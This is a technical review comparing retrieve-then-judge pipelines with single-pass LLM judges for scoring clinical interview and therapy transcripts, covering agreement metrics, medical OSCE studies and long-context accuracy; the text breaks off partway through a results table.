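# Retrieve-then-judge pipelines and single-pass LLM evaluation: context loss and error propagation

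## What the two designs are and how they are scored

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to decide whether a text meets a stated standard, or to score how well it does. The text is often a transcript, the written record of a conversation or of an AI agent's steps on a task. Many of the examples come from medical education. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a student interviews an actor who plays a patient while an examiner works through a checklist. Each checklist item, such as "asks when the symptoms began", is a criterion. Examiners are scarce, so researchers have begun to give the transcript and the checklist to a language model. Others have done the same with psychotherapy sessions and the logs of web-browsing agents.

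An LLM judge can be set up in two main ways. In single-pass evaluation, one model call receives the whole transcript and returns the verdict. In a retrieve-then-judge pipeline, a first step selects passages that seem relevant to the criterion, and a second step gives the verdict from those passages alone. The pipeline scored lower than the single pass in two studies of medical interviews, even though it resembles what a careful human examiner does.

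### What the model sees when it decides

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents an LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is what is being evaluated, C is the accompanying material, such as a rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only x and C to reach that verdict. The two designs differ in what they supply as x.

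In a single pass, x is the full transcript. Most such judges run zero-shot, with instructions but no worked examples. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) used a simple single-pass judge to rate hour-long therapy sessions. The model scores each criterion 0 or 1, then adds one sentence of justification, which cannot change the score because the model has already written it. One call may cover a single criterion or many, and Pillai and colleagues tried batches ranging from six items to all sixty. The judge in *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long browsing tasks for web agents, takes one rubric item per call, together with the agent's full action history and every screenshot in order.

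An evidence-first single pass keeps the same input but changes the order of the output. The model quotes its evidence before deciding, so the verdict rests partly on the quotations. In the second prompt that Pillai and colleagues tested, the model copies out one or two direct quotes per criterion (or returns an empty list), assesses them, and then assigns a score. Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, had a similar variant, in which the model lists key statements from the interview before scoring. Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026), in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs*, call their judge "zero-shot", but it is also evidence-first because it writes a justification, then supporting segments of the transcript, then true or false. Their results therefore don't compare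 bare verdicts with pipelines.

A retrieve-then-judge pipeline replaces x with selected passages, called evidence spans. If T is the transcript, c the criterion and R the retrieval step, the spans are E = R(T, c) and the verdict is J(E, c), which depends on T only through E.

The first step can use a search index. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) converts interview snippets into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It uses a query for each of eight symptoms and fetches the snippets nearest to each query (ten by default). An LLM then uses these snippets, with some added background knowledge about social situations, to decide whether the person is depressed.

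The first step can also be a language model instructed to select the relevant text. Huang and colleagues and Geathers and colleagues both built their pipelines this way, which they call "multi-step" prompting. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a complete psychiatric interview and have it select the utterances relevant to each of ten depression symptoms. A second model, a smaller text encoder trained for the purpose rather than an LLM, then scores each symptom from 0 to 6 using only the utterances selected for it. In all of these pipelines a language model reads the entire transcript, but the final judgment comes from a different model, or from a separate call to the same model, that does not read all of it.

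### The tobacco interview

An invented interview shows the difference. The patient is a man of fifty and the criterion is "quantifies the patient's tobacco use in pack-years".

| Turn | What is said |
|---|---|
| 1 | The student asks what has brought the patient in. |
| 2 | He has had a cough for six weeks. |
| 3 | The student asks whether he smokes. |
| 4 | He does, about ten cigarettes a day. |
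| 5 | The student asks whether he has coughed up any blood. |
| 6 | He hasn't, but his father died of lung cancer, and he has been "at it" himself for thirty years. |
| 7 | The student says it is too early to name a cause and proposes a chest X-ray. |
| 8 | The patient asks how soon he can have it. |
| 9 | This week, says the student, who then adds: "By my count you are at fifteen pack-years." |
| 10 | The patient says he would like help to stop. |

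The National Cancer Institute, in *Pack Year* (2020), defines the unit as cigarettes per day times years of smoking, divided by twenty. The student's figure is therefore right, since 10 × 30 / 20 = 15. Suppose the examiner counts the criterion as met only if the interview brings out both quantities and the student states the correct total. Then turns 4, 6 and 9 are all needed to show that the criterion is met.

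In a single pass, the model reads all ten turns and answers "met". If the prompt allows for a reason, the model gives one after its answer.

The evidence-first judge copies out turns 4, 6 and 9, checks the multiplication, and answers "met". Even if it copied out only turns 4 and 9, it could still get the verdict right, because the thirty years would be in its input.

The pipeline's verdict depends on which turns the first step selects. If it selects turns 4, 6 and 9, the second step has what it needs. But if it ranks turns by their similarity to the criterion, it could easily pass on 3, 4 and 9 instead, because turn 6 is mostly about blood and a father's death and never uses the word "smoke". The second step then receives ten cigarettes a day and a total of fifteen pack-years, with no duration to check the total against. Under the examiner's rule it should answer "not met", which is reasonable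 given those three turns but wrong for the whole interview. Turn 6 is a retrieval miss, a passage needed for the right verdict that the first step did not select. Here it causes a false fail, which is a met criterion marked as not met. The opposite mistake, an unmet criterion marked as met, is a false pass.

Ten turns are few enough that nobody would bother with a search. The therapy transcripts that Pillai and colleagues used average about 180.

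### Four kinds of criterion

The tobacco criterion is harder for a pipeline to score than many others would be. Some criteria depend on a single event. For example, the therapy scale in Pillai and colleagues includes "Therapist explicitly reviewed previous week's homework", and if the therapist did so, one passage is usually enough to show it.

Other criteria need several pieces of evidence, as the pack-year calculation does. In the French examinations that Huang and colleagues studied, a very similar item on tobacco consumption depends on another item, asking how often the patient smokes. Many of their criteria also join several parts with "and" or "or". Those with "and" need evidence for every part, while those with "or" need it for only one. The models sometimes required both parts of an "or" criterion. For example, given "asks about the impact of memory or concentration problems", a model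 would at times fail a student who had asked about only one of them.

A third kind of criterion is met when something does not happen. The therapy scale has "Therapist did not criticize, disapprove, or ridicule client behavior or point of view", and a medical checklist might have "gives no false reassurance". In the tobacco interview, turn 7 is the obvious place to look, because the patient has just mentioned his father's cancer and the student does not tell him it will be fine. But the student might have said so in turn 9. One passage can show that a criterion of this kind was not met, but showing that it was met takes the full transcript. A "not met" verdict on a one-event criterion also takes the full transcript, because the claim that the therapist never reviewed the homework covers the whole session. The evidence-first prompt in Pillai and colleagues allows for this. When the list of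 quotes is empty, the model is to judge from the absence of evidence and from the context of the session, which it still has.

Finally, some criteria concern the conversation as a whole. One item on the same therapy scale is "Flow of verbal interchange was smooth, with a balance of listening and talking", which two quotes would probably not be enough to establish. Geathers and colleagues similarly divide their rubric for medical interviews into items about a single moment (how the student opens the encounter), items about something that recurs (statements of empathy), and items about the overall quality of the interaction.

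The kind of criterion does not determine how strictly to read it. In turn 3, the student asks only whether the patient smokes, and the patient volunteers the number. Huang and colleagues describe almost exactly this case. Under their soft standard, the student has "inquired about smoking frequency" because the information came out. Their strict standard requires the student to ask for it or explicitly follow up on it.

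### Accuracy and its alternatives

To score a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, ideally from human experts. Take 100 criteria, of which 90 were really met, and a judge with this record:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really met | 81 | 9 (false fails) | 90 |
| Really not met | 2 (false passes) | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here (81 + 8) / 100 = 0.89. A judge that answered "met" every time without reading anything would score higher, at 0.90.

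This is a live problem in the medical studies. Huang and colleagues tested their judges on synthetic interviews with 179 criteria. In the set where the simulated student performs well, 10.6% of the criteria count as failed, so a judge that always answered "met" would score 89.4%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 89.94% with the zero-shot prompt, and the gap amounts to one criterion. The researchers made a second set by altering some of the instructions behind the dialogues so that the student would slip up. There 39.7% of criteria count as failed, the always-"met" judge falls to 60.3%, and GPT-4o's 84.92% means a good deal more. (The reference labels are themselves GPT-4o's, which the researchers reviewed and in places corrected, so these figures measure agreement with that standard and not with clinicians.)

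Recall is the share of cases truly in a class that the judge assigns to it. In the table, recall is 81/90 = 0.90 on met criteria and 8/10 = 0.80 on unmet criteria. The judge that always answers "met" has a recall of 1 on met criteria and 0 on unmet criteria. In the first step of a pipeline, recall is the share of needed passages that the step finds. If turns 4, 6 and 9 of the tobacco interview are needed, a search that returns turns 4 and 9 but misses turn 6 has a recall of two thirds.

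Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two class recalls, here (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. The always-"met" judge gets 0.50, the same as a coin toss. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this is the right measure for choosing between LLM judges, and give an example where it reverses the ranking that accuracy gives. On 1,000 samples, 8.3% of them safety violations, one judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

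When an imperfect judge is used to compare two groups, it shrinks the true difference in their pass rates, on average multiplying it by Youden's J, which is the sum of the judge's two recalls minus one. The judge in the table has a J of 0.70, so if one class of students meets 20 percentage points more of the criteria than another, the judge will report a gap of 14 points on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance using the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides labeled at random, each keeping its own proportion of each label. In the table, p_o is 0.89. The two would agree by chance on "met" 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.747 of the time and on "not met" 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017 of the time, so p_e is 0.764 and κ is 0.53. The always-"met" judge gets exactly 0. The two expert supervisors in Pillai and colleagues' study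 reached 0.71 with each other. Prompt wording can also affect kappa. When Huang and colleagues repeated their GPT-4o labeling and changed only the random seed, kappa between runs was about 0.9, but switching from strict to relaxed wording lowered it to 0.66.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases, which is one of the objections Collot and colleagues raise against it. If the judge from the table scored 100 new criteria, half of them met, with the same recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, it would get 45 of the met and 40 of the unmet criteria right. Balanced accuracy would stay at 0.85 and accuracy would fall to 0.85, but kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70, although the judge is no better than before. Kappas from two studies with very different pass rates are therefore not directly comparable.

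The measures also differ when the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no. Using a five-point scale, Geathers and colleagues reported the share of scores that matched the experts' exactly, the share within one point, and a "thresholded" accuracy, which counts a score as correct if it falls on the same side of the line between 2 and 3 as the experts' score. Thresholded accuracy has the same weakness as plain accuracy, because a judge that never gives less than 3 will do well on it if most students earn a 3 or better.

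## The case for judging the whole transcript at once

A judge that has the full transcript can, in principle, do everything that a judge with excerpts can do, because it could pick out the relevant turns itself and ignore the rest. The pipeline's verdict, J(R(T, c), c), is a function of the transcript T and the criterion c, so the best possible rule for reaching a verdict from T and c must be at least as accurate as the best possible pipeline.

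The reverse doesn't hold, because two transcripts can yield the same spans and deserve different verdicts. If the patient in turn 6 of the tobacco interview had been "at it" for twenty years instead of thirty, the correct total would be 10 × 20 / 20 = 10 pack-years, the student's figure of fifteen would be wrong, and the criterion would not be met. If the first step sends only turns 3, 4 and 9 to the second step, the second step receives the same text for both versions of the interview. Any verdict it gives will be wrong for one of them, and using a better model in the second step would not help.

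This argument applies to ideal judges. A real model may use a long input poorly. Huang and colleagues tried a pipeline because they thought a full transcript might dilute a small model's attention. Only testing can show which design works better with a given model.

A single pass also avoids committing to a selection too early. Turn 6 of the tobacco interview matters only because of turns 3 and 4. Read alone, its mention of thirty years of being "at it" could refer to anything. A pipeline has to work out which turns are relevant before it starts judging, and this takes much of the understanding needed for the verdict. If it leaves out a relevant turn, the second step usually has no sign that anything is missing, because the selected turns can still be coherent without it. A single-pass judge can still go back to a turn it overlooked.

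The last argument for a single pass is simplicity, since it needs only a prompt and a transcript. *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment* (Shakur, Holcomb et al., 2024) describes a retrieval pipeline built to check one thing, whether a student had summarized the patient's medical history. The pipeline cuts each transcript into about 25 chunks of 500 characters, converts the chunks to embeddings, compares them with a query, re-ranks them with a second model and sends the top five to the LLM. The researchers tried four ways of writing the query. In one, an LLM invents a summary that a doctor might give for a patient with the same complaint, and the search looks for chunks that resemble it. They also needed a validation set to choose the chunk size. A checklist of twenty items might need twenty such queries.

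The single pass did well on that item. With the whole transcript in the prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 95.7% of the examinations from 2021 and 2022, for a kappa of 0.88. (The prompt was evidence-first, since it asked for the relevant statement and a rationale before the score.)

Pipelines that use an LLM for the first step have fewer parts than this, but the LLM still reads the entire transcript in that step.

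### Ten interviews scored by experts

Geathers and colleagues compared the designs on ten recorded interviews, each 7 to 30 minutes long and based on a different case. In four, the student took a history of groin or chest pain, three were counseling sessions about smoking, exercise or nutrition, and three were dental. Medical educators at the University of Connecticut, who had written the cases, provided the reference scores. They used the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 items scored from 1 to 5, and agreed on 174 scores across the ten interviews. The scale describes only scores of 1, 3 and 5, so the researchers wrote descriptions of 2 and 4 for the models.

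The study tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each scored the interviews with four kinds of prompt: zero-shot, the evidence-first variant that lists key statements, a few-shot prompt with up to five example statements with suitable scores, and the multi-step pipeline.

With the zero-shot prompt, the models put 83% to 88% of scores on the correct side of the cutoff between 2 and 3. None of the other three prompts did better than zero-shot when applied to every item, and multi-step prompting lowered accuracy for all four models.

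Geathers and colleagues attribute this to the retrieval step, where they say the models failed to find all the relevant parts of the transcript, especially for items that depend on the whole interview. That is plausible, but they don't report how many passages were missed, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models missed a passage or lacked the context around it. The scale is also a hard test for a pipeline because so many of its items concern things that recur or the overall quality of the conversation. The loss might be smaller on a checklist of single events.

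The best prompt varied from item to item. When the researchers used the best prompt for each item, accuracy rose above the zero-shot level, so a pipeline may suit some items even if it is a bad default. But they chose those prompts using the same interviews on which they measured accuracy, so they call the figure a theoretical upper bound.

The bound could be quite far from the truth. The 174 scores cover 28 items, or about six scores per item. Suppose that all four prompts were equally good on some item, that each gave the exact expert score 40% of the time, and that their errors were independent. The best of the four would still appear to be right about 60% of the time on six interviews, just by luck. Real prompts to the same model make many of the same errors, so the true inflation would be smaller than 20 points. The gain in the study was also smaller, at eight points, and luck could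 easily produce a rise of that size. The paper's highest exact accuracy is 0.44 in the abstract and 0.52 in the results section, and the second figure probably includes the item-by-item selection.

Ten interviews is also a small sample for comparing averages, and ten others might have given a different result. Randomness in the model's output is a smaller concern, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores in five runs of the zero-shot prompt (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.98).

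### French examinations with 179 criteria

Huang and colleagues took their 179 yes-or-no criteria from ten stations (the scripted scenarios of an OSCE) in French training material, leaving out any that required a device or a physical maneuver. GPT-4o wrote both the ordinary and the flawed dialogue for each station.

They were mainly interested in models that a medical school could run on its own hardware, which keeps patient and student data in house, so most have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The table gives accuracy in percent, without the helper tools they also tried.

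| Transcripts | Model | Zero-shot | Multi-step | Fewer criteria right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | gpt-4o | 89.94 | 87.15 | 5 |
| Ordinary | qwen3-32b | 90.50 | 86.03 | 8 |
| Ordinary | deepseek-r1-32b | 83.80 | 70.95 | 23 |
| Ordinary | gpt-oss-20b | 86.59 | 69.27 | 31 |
| Flawed | gpt-4o | 84.92 | 83.80 | 2 |
| Flawed | qwen3-32b | 84.36 | 81.01 | 6 |
| Flawed | deepseek-r1-32b | 83.24 | 79.89 | 6 |
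| Flawed | gpt-oss-20b | 87.71 | 83.24 | 8 |
| Flawed | qwen3-8b | 83.24 | 69.83 | 24 |
| Flawed | ministral-8b | 71.51 | 59.78 | 21 |

The pipeline scored lower in every row. For these models it also scored lower with each helper tool. One tool splits composite criteria into parts, and the other adds medical definitions to the prompt. The exception is llama3.1-8b, the weakest model in the study, which showed no clear loss on the flawed transcripts. It had little accuracy to lose, because it scored below 60% there in either design, less than a judge that always answered "met".

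On the flawed transcripts, the two 8-billion-parameter models in the table lost the most from the pipeline, although it was supposed to help small models. The simplest explanation is that selecting evidence is also hard, so a model that struggles to judge a full transcript will also struggle to search it.

After reviewing the output by hand, Huang and colleagues named two main causes, context loss and error propagation. Context loss occurs because the second step receives only fragments of the conversation. Error propagation occurs when the first step misses relevant evidence, which leads to a wrong verdict. They found error propagation especially common because the information relevant to a criterion was often spread over several turns. They don't give counts for either cause.

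Both deepseek-r1-32b and gpt-oss-20b lose much more on the ordinary transcripts. This would make sense if missed passages mostly cause met criteria to be marked as unmet, because that set has more met criteria. A judge that always answers "met" scores 89.4% on that set. All four multi-step scores are below that, and only GPT-4o and qwen3-32b beat it in a single pass.

### How much the French results can show

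One criterion is worth 0.56 points (100 / 179), so some of the differences come from only a few verdicts. For example, GPT-4o got 152 of the flawed criteria right in a single pass and 150 with the pipeline.

Statisticians use McNemar's test to compare two judges on the same criteria. The test uses only the criteria that one judge got right and the other got wrong, and compares how many of these each judge got right. Huang and colleagues don't report those counts, but their totals limit what the counts can be. For GPT-4o on the flawed transcripts, the most favorable case for the single pass is that the designs differed on only two criteria and it was right on both. If the designs were equally good, a split that lopsided would still happen half the time. On the ordinary transcripts, the most favorable case is five out of five, which would happen about 6% of the time. Any further disagreements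 would have to be divided equally between the two designs, which would weaken the evidence. GPT-4o's results on their own therefore do not show that the pipeline is worse.

For gpt-oss-20b on the ordinary transcripts, the single pass was wrong on 24 criteria. In the case least favorable to the single pass, the pipeline got all 24 of those right, and the single pass was right on 55 that the pipeline got wrong. Even that split would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The same reasoning gives a chance below 2% for deepseek-r1-32b on the ordinary transcripts and for qwen3-8b on the flawed ones. These calculations treat the 179 criteria as independent, which isn't quite true because they come from only ten stations. Still, three of the losses are too large to attribute to chance errors in a few verdicts.

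Each setting was also run only once, at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the output. The repeat runs of GPT-4o's labeling, with their kappa of about 0.9, give a rough idea of how much this matters. On the flawed set, where 60.3% of criteria count as met, two runs would agree by chance on 0.603² + 0.397² = 0.52 of verdicts, so a kappa of 0.9 means that they agree on 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.95. About nine of the 179 verdicts would change from one run to the next. Some changes would correct errors and others would introduce them, so the number correct would typically move by about three. If the evaluation prompt is as stable as the labeling prompt, GPT-4o's difference of two criteria on the flawed set is smaller than what running the same prompt twice might produce. Repeating the runs would have settled this. In Takahashi (2026), GPT-5 Pro and o1 Pro scored each medical interview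 five times.

The reference labels are a more awkward problem because they may favor one design. GPT-4o produced them, giving a justification and supporting evidence with each verdict, much as the zero-shot judge does. When a criterion is debatable, a judge that works the same way as the labeler is more likely to agree with it, and a pipeline with a different but defensible reading will be marked wrong.

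This is unlikely to account for most of the loss. Such a bias should be strongest when GPT-4o is the judge, since it would then be agreeing with itself, yet GPT-4o lost the least of any model in the table. GPT-4o may also be better at selecting evidence, however, so this comparison is weak support. The results from Geathers and colleagues are more useful because their reference scores came from human experts, and the pipeline still did worse.

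A reference can shift accuracy by more than some of the differences in the table. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, had a DeepSeek model score 8,405 checklist items from 240 student interviews. It agreed with the examiner who had been in the room on 89.5% of them. Three experts then rescored the 882 disagreements without seeing either score, and a majority of them agreed on 818. Their score matched the model's in 65.5% of those cases and the examiner's in 27.9%. In a sample of the items on which model and examiner had agreed, the experts upheld 99.1%. Putting these together, the model was right about 96% of the time by the experts' standard, around six points higher than by the examiner's. GPT-4o and qwen3-32b both lost less than that by switching to a pipeline. (The experts' standard isn't neutral either. Feng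 and colleagues caution that a fair test of the model as a replacement for a human rater needs a reference that doesn't depend on the transcript.)

The French dialogues are also tidier than real interviews. GPT-4o wrote them in segments of about four criteria each, and they lack the usual interruptions, repetitions and changes of subject. This probably keeps the evidence for each criterion closer together, which should make the first step easier and may have favoured the pipeline. Huang and colleagues also tested two real transcripts from tutorials in which a teacher played the doctor, with 38 criteria between them. Zero-shot accuracy was 86.97% for qwen3-32b and 83.47% for GPT-4o, but they report no multi-step results for these transcripts.

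The short transcripts, however, limit the study's support for single-pass judging. French stations last seven to ten minutes, which makes a short transcript for any of these models. If a single pass starts to fail on long transcripts, which is a premise of the case for pipelines, this study would not have detected it.

### Newer models and longer sessions

Nobody seems to have used 2026 models to repeat either comparison on medical interviews. Newer results cover only the single pass, and they suggest that it can outperform a pipeline and still agree poorly with expert raters. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro each evaluate 40 Japanese training transcripts once, zero-shot. Two clinical educators scored the same transcripts on six domains, from 1 to 6, and settled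 their differences by discussion. Their average score was 5.18, against 3.68 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 4.09 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.04 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.22 for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

Both models gave much lower scores than the educators. For patient management, GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 2.93 and the educators averaged 5.20. Missing evidence can't be the reason, because both models had the whole transcript. The prompt gave them no scored examples from which to learn the local standard.

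The closest thing to a replication comes from autism assessment. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), an examiner leads a child through activities and then codes the child's behavior. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, had Qwen3.8-27B score eight items that depend mainly on speech, each from 0 to 2, and compared the results with clinicians' scores for 40 children. The sessions lasted up to 84 minutes, and the transcripts came from automatic speech recognition and had no speaker labels.

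In the direct condition, the model received the full transcript and the rubric. In the evidence condition, it first listed up to eight pieces of evidence for an item, each with a timestamp, a short quote and a neutral note, and added a summary of two or three sentences. It then scored the item from that list using the same rubric. To list the evidence, the model read the full transcript for the five items that concern the whole session. For the other three, which concern particular activities, it read only the parts of the session where those activities took place.

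The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores that penalizes errors by the square of their size, so confusing a 0 with a 2 counts four times as much as confusing a 0 with a 1.

| Item | Concerns | Full transcript | Extracted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped language | whole session | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Social response | whole session | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Reciprocal communication | whole session | 0.48 | 0.36 |
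| Rapport | whole session | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Restricted interests | whole session | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Reporting events | certain activities | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Conversation | certain activities | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Social overtures | certain activities | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mean | | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The difference in the means is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), and it comes entirely from the whole-session items, where the full transcript averaged 0.37 and the extracted evidence 0.21. On the three activity items, the extracted evidence averaged slightly higher (0.23 to 0.19), but the gap is too small to show which method is better. This pattern matches the explanation Geathers and colleagues gave for their own results, and it comes from a newer model, a different kind of session and clinician-assigned scores.

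This comparison is still exploratory. It wasn't among Lin and colleagues' preregistered main hypotheses, and with only 40 children, the figures for single items are imprecise. The model's reasoning mode was also off during evidence extraction and on during scoring, so extraction with reasoning turned on might have missed less. The full transcript also had no advantage for ranking the children by their total over the eight items. The correlation with the clinicians' totals was 0.60 for the full transcript and 0.61 for the extracted evidence.

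Direct scoring was the better design here, but it still gave the wrong score 55% of the time, mostly by giving children scores in the middle of the scale. For social response, it gave 37 of the 40 children a 1. Lin and colleagues then adjusted the model's probabilities for each possible score to correct for its general preference for some scores over others, a method called batch calibration. Agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.46, about twice the gain from using the full transcript instead of extracted evidence. However, the researchers tried this on the same 40 children after seeing the first results, and with a second model the improvement was too small to be sure of.

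They also tested whether it helps to divide a long session without discarding any of it. Using synthetic sessions, they had the model score each episode separately and combined the scores with a fixed rule. When a session contained a lot of contradictory behavior, this worked better than a calibrated single pass, with a kappa of 0.59 against at most 0.32 for the single pass. It did worse when they also made the relevant behavior sparse and buried it in up to an hour of routine talk, as in a realistic session. The best version of episode scoring then reached 0.31, while the single pass reached at least 0.48. Averaging the episode scores still gave only 0.43 when they used their own records to keep just the episodes with relevant text, which no real retrieval step could do as reliably.

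## The case for finding the evidence first

Extra text can make a model a worse judge. Irrelevant passages can distract it, and a long input can weaken its reasoning even when it finds what it needs. Some records are too long for a model to read at all. If a few hundred words of an hour-long session are enough to judge a criterion (in some tests, a tenth of a source has been enough), a model that reads only those words should do better than one that reads everything, and a person could check its evidence in a minute or two.

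Most of the evidence for this comes from tasks other than grading transcripts, such as math problems with filler added and questions about an agent's memory.

### An idea from fact-checking

Retrieve-then-judge pipelines are older than LLM judges. In the late 2010s, researchers built systems to decide whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it, or had too little information to settle it. A typical system searched for relevant articles, picked a few sentences from them, and gave only those sentences and the claim to a classifier. A single pass was impossible because the classifiers could process only a few hundred words at once and Wikipedia has millions of articles. One or two sentences were also enough to settle many claims.

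Later methods break a long text into small facts and check each one separately. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) place *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* in this tradition. They say their work descends directly from a 2023 method that lists the facts of a medical conversation to find the ones a summary leaves out.

The original reason for retrieval is weaker for transcripts, because a transcript usually fits into a model's input and its parts depend on one another. The case for a transcript pipeline therefore depends on the model judging better, or more cheaply, when it reads less.

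### Records that are too long to read

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a limit on how many it can take in. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) gives average lengths of about 16,000 and 102,000 tokens for two well-known sets of long conversations. Many current models can read conversations of either length, but smaller models often can't. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests small, fast models as possible replacements for LLM judges. Two of them had a limit of 32,000 tokens and rejected most of the items near or above that length, which lowered their overall accuracy to about 46%. On the items they did answer, they scored 74% and 70%.

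The simplest way to handle a record that is too long is to cut it. The judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) receives only the beginning and end of any transcript over 12,000 characters (roughly 3,000 tokens), and only the first 600 characters of each tool result. This is a kind of retrieval that selects by position, regardless of the criterion. In a longer version of the tobacco interview, it could keep the opening question and the goodbye but lose both of the patient's statements about smoking. Searching for relevant passages would be a better way to shorten the record.

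Truncating prompts seems to make judges less accurate. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges were consistently less accurate on prompts that exceeded their length limit than on prompts that fit. The longer prompts may also have been harder, so truncation may not explain the whole difference.

### Accuracy on longer inputs

A model may accept a long input and still judge it badly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* includes a test in which the judge reads a long context and picks the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Kev-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, scored 78% on inputs of about 4,000 tokens, which was statistically no different from the large LLM judges. Its score was about 20 points lower at 8,000 tokens and fell to 44% at 64,000, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% throughout. The 64,000-token group had only nine items, of which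 Kev-4B got four right, but its drop at 8,000 tokens was already large.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* suggests finding the relevant passages before giving a long input to a small model. In the French study, however, small models did badly when they selected their own evidence, so a search index or a larger model might have to select it for them.

Other comparisons of short and long inputs disagree. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models tried to identify a player from records of 100 to 1,000 rounds of a game. Every model did worse with longer records, even though more rounds should give more evidence about each player's behavior. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds no general rule across six datasets for how the length of the evaluated text affects judges. In one dataset, some judges were more accurate on the longer texts.

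The amount of evidence a question needs may matter more than the length of the input, according to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which re-examines five papers often cited as showing that performance declines steeply with length. One of the five tested GPT-4o on pairs of true and false claims about novels averaging 127,000 tokens. GPT-4o got 59.8% of the pairs right when a single sentence could settle them and 41.6% when they required reasoning about the whole book. A pipeline could help with the first kind but would help little with the second, since no short selection of passages would be enough.

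In another of the five papers, a retrieval system answered 60% of single-fact questions correctly regardless of the source's length. *The Architecture of Errors* treats this as proof that length is harmless once the relevant evidence is in the model's input. A supporter of pipelines would also predict this result, because the retrieval system kept that input short.

Some errors that seem to come from the length of a conversation may instead come from how the judge uses the scoring scale. *MELISSA*, a 2025 framework for judging long interviews, divides each conversation into parts and learns from human scores how to correct the judge's bias. On 100 technical interviews, the bias correction alone cut the error by more than half. Calibration also helped in the autism study.

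### Adding only filler

A long transcript usually contains more evidence, more distractions and harder questions than a short one. To isolate the effect of length, researchers can add irrelevant text to a problem that a model already solves.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them. With the essays in place, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

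Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not use it, and only the distance between the information and the question changed. On the simple task of adding three numbers from a list, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. Distraction can't explain that result. They connect it to earlier work on training, which suggests that models learn to use some positions in the input better than others.

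The larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school math, 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and nothing on the sums, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the math. (The results for Anthropic's Claude are hard to interpret, because the paper gives identical figures for two unrelated tasks.)

Du and colleagues also tested what is in effect a retrieve-then-judge pipeline, in which the model first recites the relevant information and a new call solves the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a harder test in which it had to find the answer among many documents. The small open models had the most to gain from a short input, but the researchers left them out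 of the harder test because they couldn't reliably retrieve the right information, which lowered their accuracy directly.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran a similar test on newer models that reason at length before they answer. They placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each problem. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and how much the length of its reasoning changed.

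| Model | Question alone | After Shakespeare | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 57.6 | −66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 78.0 | −31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 82.1 | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 82.6 | −44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6 | 89.6 | −16% |

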